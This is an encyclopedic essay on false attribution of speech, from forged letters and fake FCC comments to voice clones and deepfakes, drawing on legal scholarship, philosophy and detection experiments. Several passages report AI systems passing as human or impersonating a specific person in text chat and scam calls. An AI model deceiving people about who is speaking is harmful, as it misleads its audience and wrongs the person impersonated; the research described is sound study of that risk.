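# False attribution of speech as a harm distinct from false content

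## Two ways a message can be false

False attribution of speech means presenting words as coming from someone who neither said nor authorised them, as in a forged letter, an invented newspaper quotation or a phone call in a cloned voice. During the fight over ratifying the United States Constitution, both sides printed fake letters in newspapers, and James Madison complained of "an arrant forgery" in which John Jay, a supporter of the Constitution, appeared to turn against it. Green (2019), in *Counterfeit Campaign Speech*, cites the episode as a precursor to the faked videos of candidates that are her main subject. Laws against fraud, defamation and the impersonation of officials each cover some cases. Legal scholars disagree about whether false attribution is a distinct wrong or just ordinary lying about who is speaking.

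A message's content and its source can each be false. The *content* is the message itself, whoever it comes from. The *source* is the person or body whose message it is, even if someone else typed it. If an aide drafts an announcement and the mayor approves it, the mayor is the source.

Suppose the residents of a small city get an email one morning: "The river bridge will close at noon today." The mayor's name is at the bottom. There are four possibilities.

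| | The mayor sent or approved it | A stranger sent it in the mayor's name |
|---|---|---|
| **The bridge closes at noon** | True content, true source: an ordinary public notice | True content, false source: a forgery, and an accurate one |
| **The bridge stays open** | False content, true source: the mayor has lied or made a mistake | False content, false source: a forged false alarm |

A resident can check the content by looking at the bridge at noon, but she has to call the mayor's office to check the source. Neither check answers the other question. In practice, people treat the two questions as one, since most residents will believe the bridge is closing because the mayor appears to have announced it.

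In the accurate forgery, the email's content is true, but the mayor has announced nothing. The sender may work for the bridge contractor and have wanted to give people more warning. Everyone who relies on the email gets home on time. But the mayor may have been waiting until the detour signs were up, and she now has to answer for a statement she never made. Her residents have also learned to trust an address that a stranger controls. If the sender has done something wrong, the reason cannot be that the content is false.

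Much speech is neither true nor false, and people can falsely attribute that too. "The old bridge was prettier" is an opinion, "the city will pay for your taxi" is a promise, and "would you accept a toll?" is a question. If someone falsely puts the mayor's name under any of these, the audience will believe that she has expressed a view, committed the city's money or raised the possibility of a toll. She has done none of these things, even if the forger has guessed her opinion of the old bridge exactly.

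False attribution happened on a very large scale in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, took public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular content or charging to prioritise it. The New York Attorney General later found that more than 8.5 million of the comments impersonated real people, according to the extract from the report in CircleID's *Millions of net neutrality comments received by FCC were fake* (2021). The broadband industry had hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of the firms made the responses up. They copied names and addresses they already held and said that those people had agreed to join the campaign, Fortune (2021) reported. One comment urging repeal came in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New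 York, who had died seven years earlier, according to the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. The comments were false because the people named had not sent them, even though repeal is a matter of opinion and some of the living people on the list may well have wanted it.

American scholars now tend to call this kind of falsehood "lies about the source of speech", a term from the law professor Helen Norton. *(At Least) Thirteen Ways of Looking at Election Lies* (Norton, 2018) sorts election lies by speaker, motive, subject and audience, among other things, and uses the term as a heading for deceptive aliases and forgeries that mislead voters about where a communication came from. *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* (Norton, 2022) explains that such lies work because listeners use the source to judge the credibility and quality of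 what they hear.

Her category does not match false attribution exactly. She reserves "lie" for a false assertion of fact that the speaker makes knowingly or recklessly and wants the listener to believe, so an honest misquotation falls outside it. Her category is also wider in one respect, because she treats a candidate's false claim to be the incumbent as close to a false claim to be a police officer. The candidate is speaking in her own name and misstating a fact about herself, which is false content under the definitions used here. Blitz (2020), in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods*, illustrates the difference with a man who never served in the military but tells people that he won the Medal of Honor. That is a lie about the speaker, with a true source. If he then builds a website that poses as a Defense Department register of medal winners and adds his own name to the list,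 the same false fact appears to come from the government.

### Six cases

A message can be false about its source in at least six ways. Some, but not all, involve a *named person*, a real individual to whom someone has falsely attributed the words and who might therefore have a complaint of her own.

The clearest case of false attribution is speaking as a real person. In October 2026, scammers cloned the voice of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County sheriff's office in Florida, and left a resident a voicemail. They also used Moser's picture (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). Moser, as the named person, and the resident, as the audience, could each object even if the other did not.

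A sender can also claim to speak *for* someone without pretending to be her. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an FBI warning before the 2026 midterm elections described both methods. Some scammers cloned candidates' voices, while others set up fake political action committees, the bodies that raise campaign money. Someone collecting for a fake committee doesn't have to sound like the candidate, only to claim her backing. The difference between having authority and lacking it can be small. Green notes that when voters got a fake text that seemed to come from Beto O'Rourke's Senate campaign, the sender was a volunteer on a platform the campaign itself used. He presumably had permission to send some messages, but not that one. This kind of false message also involves a named person, since the audience believes the candidate backs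 the words.

Claiming an office differs from using a real person's name. A caller who says he is "an officer with the county police", without naming a real officer, doesn't wrong any particular person by using their name. He takes the standing of the government, and Norton describes the lie as one about being the government. The harm to the audience need not involve money. The Supreme Court has read federal law to cover a man who posed as a law enforcement officer only to get someone to divulge information. In the Moser voicemail, the caller both claimed an office and impersonated a real person. Both count as *impersonation*, which here means false attribution in which the impostor speaks as another person or as the holder of an office.

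An invented quotation reports words that a person never said, without anyone posing as that person. *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (Blitz, 2018) gives several examples, including a story published before the 2016 election by a site run from Veles, in Macedonia. The story invented a 2013 remark in which Hillary Clinton supposedly encouraged people like Donald Trump to stand for election, calling them honest and impossible to buy. This case fits the two-by-two table imperfectly, because the false source, "Clinton said this", is part of the *content* of the website's own story. Selective editing fits even less well, because the person did say the words. Green imagines a candidate who tells a crowd "I don't believe we should get rid of all immigrants!" and an opponent who broadcasts only the last seven words. She would leave most such editing out of her proposed ban because the press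 can find and air the full clip.

When the speaker is invented, no real person has words falsely attributed to them. Besides the 8.5 million impersonations, the Attorney General found another 9.3 million comments, these *supporting* net neutrality, that used fictitious identities. One person submitted most of them. Blitz recounts how a journalist for *Science* tested peer review by sending versions of a made-up cancer study to more than 300 open-access journals, under a false name and from a university that did not exist. More than half accepted it. Only the audience, or perhaps a group the invented person claims to belong to, can complain of being deceived. Norton gives the example of fake Facebook pages from 2016, supposedly by two Black men, that urged Black voters to boycott the election. Pseudonyms also name no real person, and many are harmless.

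Finally, an AI system can pass as human without claiming to be anyone. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) cites earlier trials in which judges took GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, for a human in 73% of games. The paper's own experiment tested the harder task of passing as a specific person with people who knew that person, using a system built on ten years of one author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the system over the author's human friends, who were also pretending to be the author, in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. A system that succeeds at the harder task attributes words to a real person who didn't write them, whereas a chatbot that passes for a generic human deceives its audience without attributing its words to any named person.

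### Some American legal terms

Much of the argument about whether the law may forbid any of this concerns the First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging freedom of speech. The textbook chapter *Free Speech and Social Media* explains that the Amendment binds government actors in their official capacity, not private ones. A law that jails someone for forging a letter therefore raises a constitutional question that a newspaper's decision to discard the letter does not. Aaron Terr, an attorney at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Reason (2023) that the Amendment presumptively protects all speech outside a few narrow categories that the Supreme Court has defined. Those categories include fraud and defamation but not falsehood in general, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against lying about military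 medals.

A *content-based law* applies to speech because of its message. A ban on emails about bridges would be content-based, unlike a cap on how many emails anyone may send in an hour. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's rules for signs, the majority said it would apply the strictest test to every content-based distinction, however innocent the government's motive. Norton sides with Justices Breyer and Kagan, who thought that rule too sweeping. It is not obvious whether a ban on false signatures is content-based. The ban would apply equally to emails about bridges and emails about tolls, but an official could not enforce it without reading the name at the bottom, and Norton describes the *Reed* rule as also covering distinctions between speakers.

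The classification determines what the government has to prove. Under *strict scrutiny*, it must show a compelling interest and no way of serving it that restricts less speech, a hurdle that Blitz calls "almost impossible for government to overcome". *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to satisfy, and laws often survive it. The interest has to be important rather than compelling, and the law may restrict more speech than necessary as long as the excess isn't substantial.

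*Actual malice* means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, with or without spite. The term comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which requires public officials who sue for defamation to prove it. Volokh points out in *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?* that the same decision protects even deliberate lies about the government itself. The test can give different answers for the content and source of the bridge email, because the stranger who wrote it may sincerely believe that the bridge will close but knows that the mayor did not write the email.

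### One wrong or two

On one view, a false attribution is a false statement of fact like any other. An email with the mayor's name on it makes two claims, that the bridge will close and that the mayor is announcing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Criminal Impersonation and Criminal Libel* treats one use of impersonation statutes this way, as punishment for a kind of libel in which someone damages another person's reputation by posing as them and saying offensive things. Blitz observes that scholars who write about deepfakes (realistic video or audio fabricated by software) often start from a similar assumption, that if the Constitution protects verbal lies, it also protects visual ones until they cause the kind of harm the law already recognises. On this view, a court should look for lost money or a damaged reputation, and leave the speaker alone if it finds neither. This approach has the advantage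 of giving the government no new power over speech.

Green argues that counterfeit campaign speech "is different than a lie" and closer to fraud or identity theft. Her proposed ban would apply whatever the fake candidate says, so it would cover even a flattering fake, such as a supporter's video in which a candidate with a history of racist remarks praises minorities. Blitz reaches a related conclusion in his 2018 essay. He argues that readers can treat a doubtful claim with scepticism and look elsewhere for confirmation, but a forged newspaper or recording corrupts the sources they would check. He considers the objection that people learned to distrust photographs and can learn to distrust audio, and replies that they would then have to rely on verbal reports, which are even easier to fake.

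These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Blitz's is about the audience and its means of checking, so it applies to an invented newspaper as much as to a forged mayor, and it gives the mayor no particular claim. Green limits her ban to candidates and requires an intent to deceive voters and distort the election. Neither argument quite shows that the named person is wronged when the forged words are accurate and nobody is worse off for believing them. Someone who thinks false attribution is a separate wrong will say the mayor can complain about the bridge email simply because she never sent it, while someone who thinks it is one more lie will want her to point to some damage first.

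## What is wrong with speaking as someone else

Suppose the bridge in the small city has reopened and a stranger emails the residents in the mayor's name: "The bridge is open again. I am grateful to the crew who worked through the night." Everything in the email is true, including the mayor's gratitude. The message makes her look gracious, and nobody who believes it loses anything. If the stranger has still done something wrong, we should be able to say whom he has wronged. Philosophers have argued that he wrongs the residents, who relied on an assurance the mayor never gave; the mayor, who had the right to decide what was said in her name; or the public, which needs to be able to trust signatures and recordings. The opposing view is that the stranger has told a small lie about who wrote an email, and that the ethics of lying already covers it.

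### An assurance nobody gave

Richard Moran, in *The Exchange of Words* (2018), holds that a speaker who tells you something openly takes responsibility for its truth, beyond giving you evidence for it, and so gives you a right to complain to her if it is false or if she had no grounds for it. The claim goes back to his paper *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), which distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Peter Graham gives an example in his review of the book. If he walks to the fridge for a beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it, but he has vouched for that only once he tells you.

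The hearer's right to complain also gives her a reason to believe the speaker. In Graham's reconstruction, she can reason that he would not have exposed himself to complaint without good grounds, so he probably has them. Someone who overhears the remark can reason the same way, though he has no right to complain. Drivers likewise expect one another to keep near the speed limit, although only the police can enforce it.

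This reasoning fails when the message is forged, because the stranger exposes the mayor rather than himself to complaint.

1. Someone who tells an audience something takes responsibility for its truth, and part of the audience's reason to believe it is that she has done so.
2. A forged message presents the named person as having taken that responsibility, and she has not.
3. The audience therefore relies on an assurance that does not exist, whether or not the message is true.
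4. Deliberately getting people to rely on an assurance that does not exist wrongs them.

This argument applies to the thank-you email even though the email is true and harmless. A driver who is given a forged insurance certificate is uninsured even if she never has an accident. Likewise, if the repair had failed, the residents would have gone to the mayor for an explanation that she didn't owe them.

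Seana Shiffrin reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of lying. In *Speech Matters* (2014) she argues that people have no direct access to one another's minds and depend on sincere speech to learn what others think, so a liar misuses the channel that makes such knowledge possible. Robert Mark Simpson, in his review of the book, suggests that one could define community by the reliable channels that people keep open between them. For Shiffrin, a liar presents something as her belief when she does not believe it, so a lie can still be true about the world. The stranger believes that the bridge is open, so he isn't lying about that, but he is lying about whose thoughts the residents are reading. When they see "I am grateful", they think they have learned this from the mayor, but the stranger has only guessed it correctly.

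The reach of the assurance argument depends on how much ordinary speech works as Moran describes. Graham accepts that people sometimes give assurances in this sense but doubts that they do so whenever they tell someone something. Young children tell us where their toys are without vouching for anything, and he thinks people can hedge a claim but not an assurance. If he is right, the argument fits a forged official notice better than a forged offhand remark. The argument also gives the mayor no complaint of her own, because only the residents received the empty assurance.

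### The mayor's word

Some acts, such as promising, consenting, apologising and resigning, require a person's own decision. Nobody else can do these things for her unless she has authorised them to, as she might a spokesperson. The philosopher David Owens argues that people have an interest in holding such powers for their own sake, whether or not using them leaves anyone better off. That would explain why you wrong a man if you promise not to photograph him and then secretly photograph him, even if nobody ever finds out. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) extends the idea to faked speech and conduct.

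1. People have an interest in deciding for themselves what they say, promise and agree to, apart from any benefit or harm that follows.
2. A forger presents someone as having made such a decision when she has not.
3. That violates her interest even if she would have made the same decision and loses nothing.
4. So the forger wrongs her.

Kirkpatrick's main example is a cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay by cheque, but B first steals the chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The cheque records a real debt, and B gets money he was owed, but Kirkpatrick thinks B has plainly wronged A by taking over a decision that was A's to make. He adds that B would still have wronged A if B had died on the way to the bank, before cashing the cheque.

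This shows that an accurate forgery can wrong the person named, but it doesn't quite isolate the reason, because B also violated property rights by stealing a chequebook and taking money from someone else's account. A better test is a case that doesn't involve property. Suppose the mayor has insulted a shopkeeper and regrets it, but hasn't yet apologised. A friend of hers sends the shopkeeper a graceful apology in her name. The letter describes her feelings exactly, and the shopkeeper is pleased. The mayor still hasn't apologised, and now she can't easily do so, because a second apology would look odd and a correction would hurt the shopkeeper again. The friend meant well and guessed her feelings correctly, but he made a decision that was hers to make.

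One could object that a forger cannot really use anyone else's powers, because a forged promise doesn't bind the mayor and forged consent isn't consent. On this view, she has lost nothing, and the forger has only made people think she has. The best answer is that other people's beliefs about what she has said change what she has to do next.

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) call this effect *illocutionary harm*, which someone suffers when others illegitimately force her to say something she did not want to say. They retell a legend in which Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. The aide objected that nobody would believe it, and Johnson replied that he wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen think the opponent has suffered a harm even if everyone accepts his denial, because someone has abused him in his capacity as a speaker.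 They compare him with people whom totalitarian governments forced to write confessions.

Rini and Cohen also argue that the harm can occur when the forged words are true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi didn't want to deny that she was gay but wasn't ready to discuss it, so she avoided the subject for several years, and respectable publications left it alone. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead released a deepfake in which she announced that she was a proud lesbian. The press would have reported the announcement as news unless she denied making it, and then she would have had to confirm or deny that she was gay. Kristen Roupenian's short story "Cat Person" has a smaller example. Margot's friend takes her phone and texts a man that Margot isn't interested in him. The message is true, and though Margot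 would never have put it so bluntly, she can't bring herself to disown it.

The Johnson legend shows that a rumour can force a denial without attributing any words to its target, so illocutionary harm isn't peculiar to false attribution. The de Rossi example is more specific to it. She could stay silent about the photographs because she hadn't said anything about them. If someone had forged a statement from her, people would have taken her silence to mean that she stood by it. The mayor has a mild version of this problem. Once a reporter asks her about the thank-you email, she must either accept credit for words she didn't write or publicly disown a thank-you that she meant. The forgery is harmless only while she doesn't know about it. If she never finds out, Rini and Cohen's argument doesn't apply, and her complaint rests entirely on the interest that Owens describes.

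### Faces and voices

Most philosophical writing on the subject since 2018 has been about deepfakes, and much of it is about what could be wrong with using someone's face or voice. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, starts by denying that deepfakes are wrong in themselves. Deepfake methods can restore a voice to someone who has lost it to illness, and the makers of the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used similar ones to hide the faces of persecuted gay people. She judges a particular deepfake by whether the person shown would object to how it represents them, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended.

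De Ruiter considers the lack of consent the most distinctive of these, and bases it on a *right to digital self-representation*. Under this right, others may not manipulate data from a person's face or voice to produce realistic footage that presents them in ways they would object to. She supports it partly with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat people merely as means, but thinks this is too general to explain what is special about a deepfake. She therefore adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people do not have bodies but *are* bodies. Others recognise us by our faces and voices, and we express ourselves through them. She cites women who had found themselves in fake pornography, including Kate, who said the footage was so believable that "you desperately want to say, 'That's not me!'"

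De Ruiter also takes up the term "persona plagiarism" from Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson. A plagiarist takes credit for someone else's work, while the maker of a deepfake credits his own work to someone else. That description fits every kind of false attribution, including a forged email. The right De Ruiter proposes is narrower. It protects only faces and voices, so it would cover a message with the same thanks in the mayor's cloned voice but not the email. But the mayor might not object to the voice message. De Ruiter accepts a deepfake that the person is not likely to disapprove of, provided that it is clearly labelled and its maker has no bad intent. If the mayor would have been happy with the voice message, the remaining wrong is that it deceives the residents. German law has a related idea, that people may define their own social image.

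Kirkpatrick thinks an account like de Ruiter's leaves something out. He imagines a performer in pornographic films and a faker who recreates one of the performer's published scenes frame by frame. The public already knows everything the copy shows, and the performer agreed to the original, so the copy doesn't misrepresent anyone's social identity. Kirkpatrick thinks the faker still wrongs the performer by producing a performance that the performer never gave. De Ruiter can't explain this wrong by pointing out that the performer would object, because her test covers only objections to *how* someone appears. The performer chose to appear this way and would be objecting to who made the film.

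Kirkpatrick restricts his claim to a right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of someone's biometric data as raw material for a synthetic performance, so that it doesn't rule out portraits, caricatures and photographs that people show to their hairdressers. He distinguishes a painter's interpretation of a subject from a deepfake program's processing of one. The restriction protects artists but excludes his own best example, since B forged the cheque with a pen. It also means that a clearly labelled deepfake is wrong unless the person agreed to it. Kirkpatrick accepts this, but a label that everyone reads removes the false attribution, so any remaining wrong is a different one. His broader idea, that people should be the source of whatever others present as their acts, is more useful for forged letters and invented quotations.

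Rini and Cohen list two further harms, only one of which depends on deceiving someone about the source. *Virtual domination* is the harm of making someone appear in sexual scenes against her will. Its victims suffer it even when every viewer knows the video is fake. *Panoptic gaslighting* depends on deceiving the named person herself. Someone could show her a stream of slightly altered videos until she distrusts her own memory. Psychologists have already produced the basic effect by showing people faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. The participants were willing to sign false confessions, and many made up reasons why they might have cheated. In panoptic gaslighting the named person is also the audience, and she may end up honouring a promise that a video falsely shows her making.

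### Trust in recordings and signatures

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) focuses on everyone who relies on what others say. Rini argues that recordings keep speakers honest in two ways. Sometimes they correct a false account after the event. Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until the release of a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. More often, people are careful about what they say because someone might have been recording. When Donald Trump hinted in 2017 that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, and then produced none, many observers took this as a point in Comey's favour. Comey had known that tapes might exist, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth.

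Recordings can do this because viewers don't treat them as one more person's word. Rini recalls looking at a painting of a Sicilian temple she had visited and feeling that something was off. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view. She fears that recordings will become like paintings, which are only as credible as their maker's reputation.

1. People speak more truthfully because a recording might contradict them.
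2. A recording can do this only while people trust it more than the mere word of whoever produced it.
3. Deepfakes, together with false claims that genuine recordings are deepfakes, wear that trust away.
4. So deepfakes weaken a check on what everyone says, even if they fool nobody.

One objection is that Photoshop and earlier trickery did not ruin photographs. She replies partly that video grips people more. Deepfake software can also produce a second recording to back up the first when someone challenges it.

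Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that trust in recordings has always depended on the people behind them. People trust a press photograph, much as they trust a thermometer, because they rely on those who make, maintain and use such things to follow certain rules. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observes that digital editing caused no catastrophe because newsrooms treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. On this view, deceptive deepfakes make video less reliable but do not change the kind of knowledge it gives. Crippen, in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, also argues that photographic trickery is old and need not lead to a post-truth world. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that in liberal party politics with sophisticated mass media, whether deepfakes can do major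 harm depends heavily on circumstances.

These replies count against Rini's forecast, but not against having a rule. If recordings are trustworthy because people who fake them face sanctions, someone has to keep imposing those sanctions. Habgood-Coote himself treats passing off an inaccurate deepfake as real as breaching the norms viewers depend on.

A signature, unlike a recording, was never independent evidence of what happened. It saves people from having to check with the person named. Residents who learn that strangers send emails in the mayor's name will start phoning her office, which is a real harm, though far from a collapse of public knowledge. The thank-you email does this harm only if someone exposes the forgery, since one undetected forgery leaves trust unchanged. The public-trust argument is therefore better support for a general rule against forging than an account of what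 was wrong with this email.

A comparison with counterfeit money suggests a way to close the gap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew it in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, 2023), where he called AI systems that pass for human the most dangerous artifacts in human history. He argued that governments should outlaw making them and passing them on, with severe penalties, as they do with false banknotes. Democracy depends on the informed consent of citizens, and whoever controls convincing fake people can manipulate what citizens notice and believe. A person who spends one convincing counterfeit note may harm nobody in particular, since the shopkeeper can spend it again, but he still wrongs the public by taking advantage of everyone else's restraint.

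If the email is like counterfeit money, the public has a complaint but the mayor has no special one, just as the person pictured on a banknote has no special complaint against a counterfeiter. This fits Dennett's argument, since his counterfeit people need not resemble anyone real. The comparison is weaker on another point, because a false banknote is worthless once people know what it is, while a chatbot that passes for human can give good directions to the bridge. Only the impression that a person is there is counterfeit, and a plain label would remove it.

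### The case for calling it an ordinary lie

None of these arguments yet shows that we need a separate category for false attribution. "I am the mayor" is a false statement of fact, and someone who forges the mayor's signature makes the same statement without words. Someone who holds the *ordinary-lie view* can argue as follows.

1. A false attribution asserts that the named person said or authorised certain words.
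2. The forger knows that this is false and wants the audience to believe it.
3. He is therefore lying, and lying wrongs the audience even when it does no damage.
4. If he also injures the named person's reputation, takes her property or uses her body or image without consent, she has a complaint for that reason.
5. If he has done none of these things, she has no complaint left.

The true, flattering and harmless email is a problem for the view that only false content or measurable damage can make a message wrong, but not for the ordinary-lie view, because the stranger lies about the email's source. Shiffrin's account supports the ordinary-lie view, since the stranger presents something he doesn't believe, namely that the mayor is speaking. Moran's does too, because the stranger has himself assured the residents that the message came from her, and they can complain to him if they find him.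 Moran's account also explains why this lie matters more to them than a lie about a trivial detail of the sender's life would.

Rini and Cohen also concede that the kinds of illocutionary harm they describe are not new in a strictly logical sense, since a forged letter or an edited video could cause them. They say the difference is how easily anyone can now do this. They cite Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, who lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy after someone cut a single word out of a video of his speech. Accounts of lying, reputation and unjust punishment seem to cover his case. De Ruiter's factors include deception and bad intent, neither of which is specific to deepfakes. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* analyses typical deepfakes through the philosophy of honesty, which fits the view that they are mainly a way of being dishonest.

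The hardest challenge for those who think false attribution is a separate wrong is to explain what is special about speech. A false report that the mayor promised to pay for people's taxis makes them think she owes them money, but a false report that she drove into a parked car makes its owner think the same. Both are lies about what she did and may force her to respond, yet nobody thinks lies about car accidents need a separate theory.

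One reply is that if she had damaged the car, she would owe money for it whether or not she chose to, whereas a promise creates a debt only because she decides that it should. Similarly, an apology counts as one only if it is hers. A liar who invents the collision misstates the facts of her life, but a forger who invents the promise presents her as having used a power that exists so that she can decide when to use it. This reply is strong for promises, consent, apologies and resignations. It is weaker for a remark that the old bridge was prettier, which would commit her to very little. Moran's theory would extend the reply to every statement of fact, because he thinks that telling people something always makes the speaker answerable to them for it. Anyone who shares Graham's doubts about that will apply the reply to far fewer statements.

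Each view does better with different cases. The ordinary-lie view easily explains why inventing a resident is wrong, since the audience is deceived as much as if she were real, even though there is nobody whose authority the inventor could have usurped. It also explains why a prank between friends is trivial and a forged request for money is serious. It fits Green's example of a fake that flatters a candidate with a racist record, since the fake misleads voters about him and it would be strange to call him the main victim.

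The argument from the mayor's authority explains the forged apology better. An ordinary-lie theorist can say that the friend deceived the shopkeeper, but that doesn't explain how the friend wronged the mayor. The argument from authority also explains why a patient has a complaint against someone who forges her signature on a consent form, even if she would have agreed to the operation and the surgeon cancels it before anyone touches her.

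The false net neutrality comments fall between these cases. Suppose a marketing firm filed a comment supporting repeal in the name of someone who did favour it, without asking him. On the ordinary-lie view, the firm's only wrong was lying to the Federal Communications Commission, since it reported his opinion correctly and did him no damage. But a comment to a regulator is also a way of taking part in a public decision, and he had not decided to take part. If he is entitled to be annoyed, his reason is close to that of a voter who finds that somebody has already cast his ballot for the candidate he preferred.

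## How often people are deceived about the speaker, and what follows

If people usually recognized false attributions, there would be less reason to make special rules about them. Most laboratory tests measure whether people can tell a machine from a human, not whether they can tell who is speaking. Listeners who correctly judge a voice to be human can still be wrong about whose it is if the speaker is a skilled mimic. A patient who speaks through a clone of the voice she has lost is still the true speaker, even though the voice is artificial. Wellyanto and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can identify the speaker with their Personal Imitation Game, in which players have to work out which of two correspondents is their friend.

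### Telling a friend from an impostor

Each round involves three people who know one another. The interrogator chats by text with the other two, who appear only as X and Y. One is the target, whose name the interrogator knows and who behaves normally, and the other pretends to be the target. The interrogator has at most ten minutes to decide which is the real one. The players have to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Anyone who tries to identify the target by asking about, for example, last year's birthday present risks losing the prize money.

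Ten groups of friends first played 30 rounds without AI. Interrogators identified the target in 17 rounds (57%), too few to show that they did better than a coin toss. Those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average.

The researchers then built an AI system to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model now out of service, a short autobiography of him, his personality test results and notes on his writing style. Before each reply, the system also retrieved the 50 most relevant excerpts from ten years of his messages. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for more than six years on average, played against it without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds the system took his place against a friend imitating him, so both players were impostors. In 20 other rounds it played against the author himself.

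The system's 7 wins over the friends and the author's 13 wins over the system could both have been chance. It would have taken 9 and 15 wins to rule out guessing by the usual standard. So the experiment can't show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it does worse than the author himself. He was also at a disadvantage in those 20 rounds because he had to keep up two chats at once. It may be more telling that only 6 of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected any player was an AI.

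Spotting an impostor is harder in the game than in ordinary life in one way, because a friend who gets an odd text can ask a personal question. But it is easier in another, because the interrogators knew that one of the two players was lying, while most people who open a message aren't looking for an impostor. Some participants noticed that the system overused the author's favourite emojis or didn't argue back when called incompetent, which only people who knew him could have noticed. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a similar test on another person's archive, in which the imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, who are most of the people who receive a message from a mayor or a bank.

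### Recognising a voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall of January 2024. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some clips were clones. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. When the clips were of two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

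Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They did much worse, correctly identifying 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures, taken from interviews and podcasts. They judged a clone and the real person it copied to be different speakers 41% of the time. They made the same judgment in 31% of responses when both recordings were real but came from separate occasions, since people sound different from one interview to the next. Cloning therefore raised the rate by only about ten percentage points. Barrington and colleagues' volunteers all recorded themselves through the same web application, which probably made their real clips easier to match.

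Most of these listeners were comparing voices they didn't know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another 2025 experiment with unfamiliar voices, cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) found some support for this in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*. They recruited pairs of people who knew each other, cloned their voices, and had 47 of these people and 47 strangers rate the clones. The familiar listeners rated the clones as less trustworthy than the real recordings, or at best equally trustworthy. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings.

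Knowing the speaker may not help much in an actual phone call, though. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls between seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a caller ID that the recipient trusted. Participants found the combination highly persuasive, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a family codeword. Fourteen people are too few to give a success rate, but the study included the trusted number and the caller's request, which most listening tests leave out.

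People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy here, as it was in the text game. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people classified 16 scam-style clips as human or AI, and they were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong.

### What the name adds

These studies measure how often people mistake the source, but not how much difference the mistake makes. To measure that, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and change only the speaker they are attributed to.

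In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some were told that an article about atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it was from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Across four topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source and 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the gap had closed, because agreement had fallen in the first group and risen in the second. People apparently remembered the argument better than they remembered its source. A forger who uses a trusted name therefore gets most of his advantage at once, which is enough if he wants a same-day bank transfer or a vote the next day.

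Who is said to support an idea can also influence people more than the idea itself. In experiments Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, Americans judged a generous or a strict welfare plan after being told which political party supported it. Their verdicts depended almost entirely on the party, and they denied that it had influenced them. So someone who forges a party's endorsement of a policy may change more minds than someone who lies about what the policy would do.

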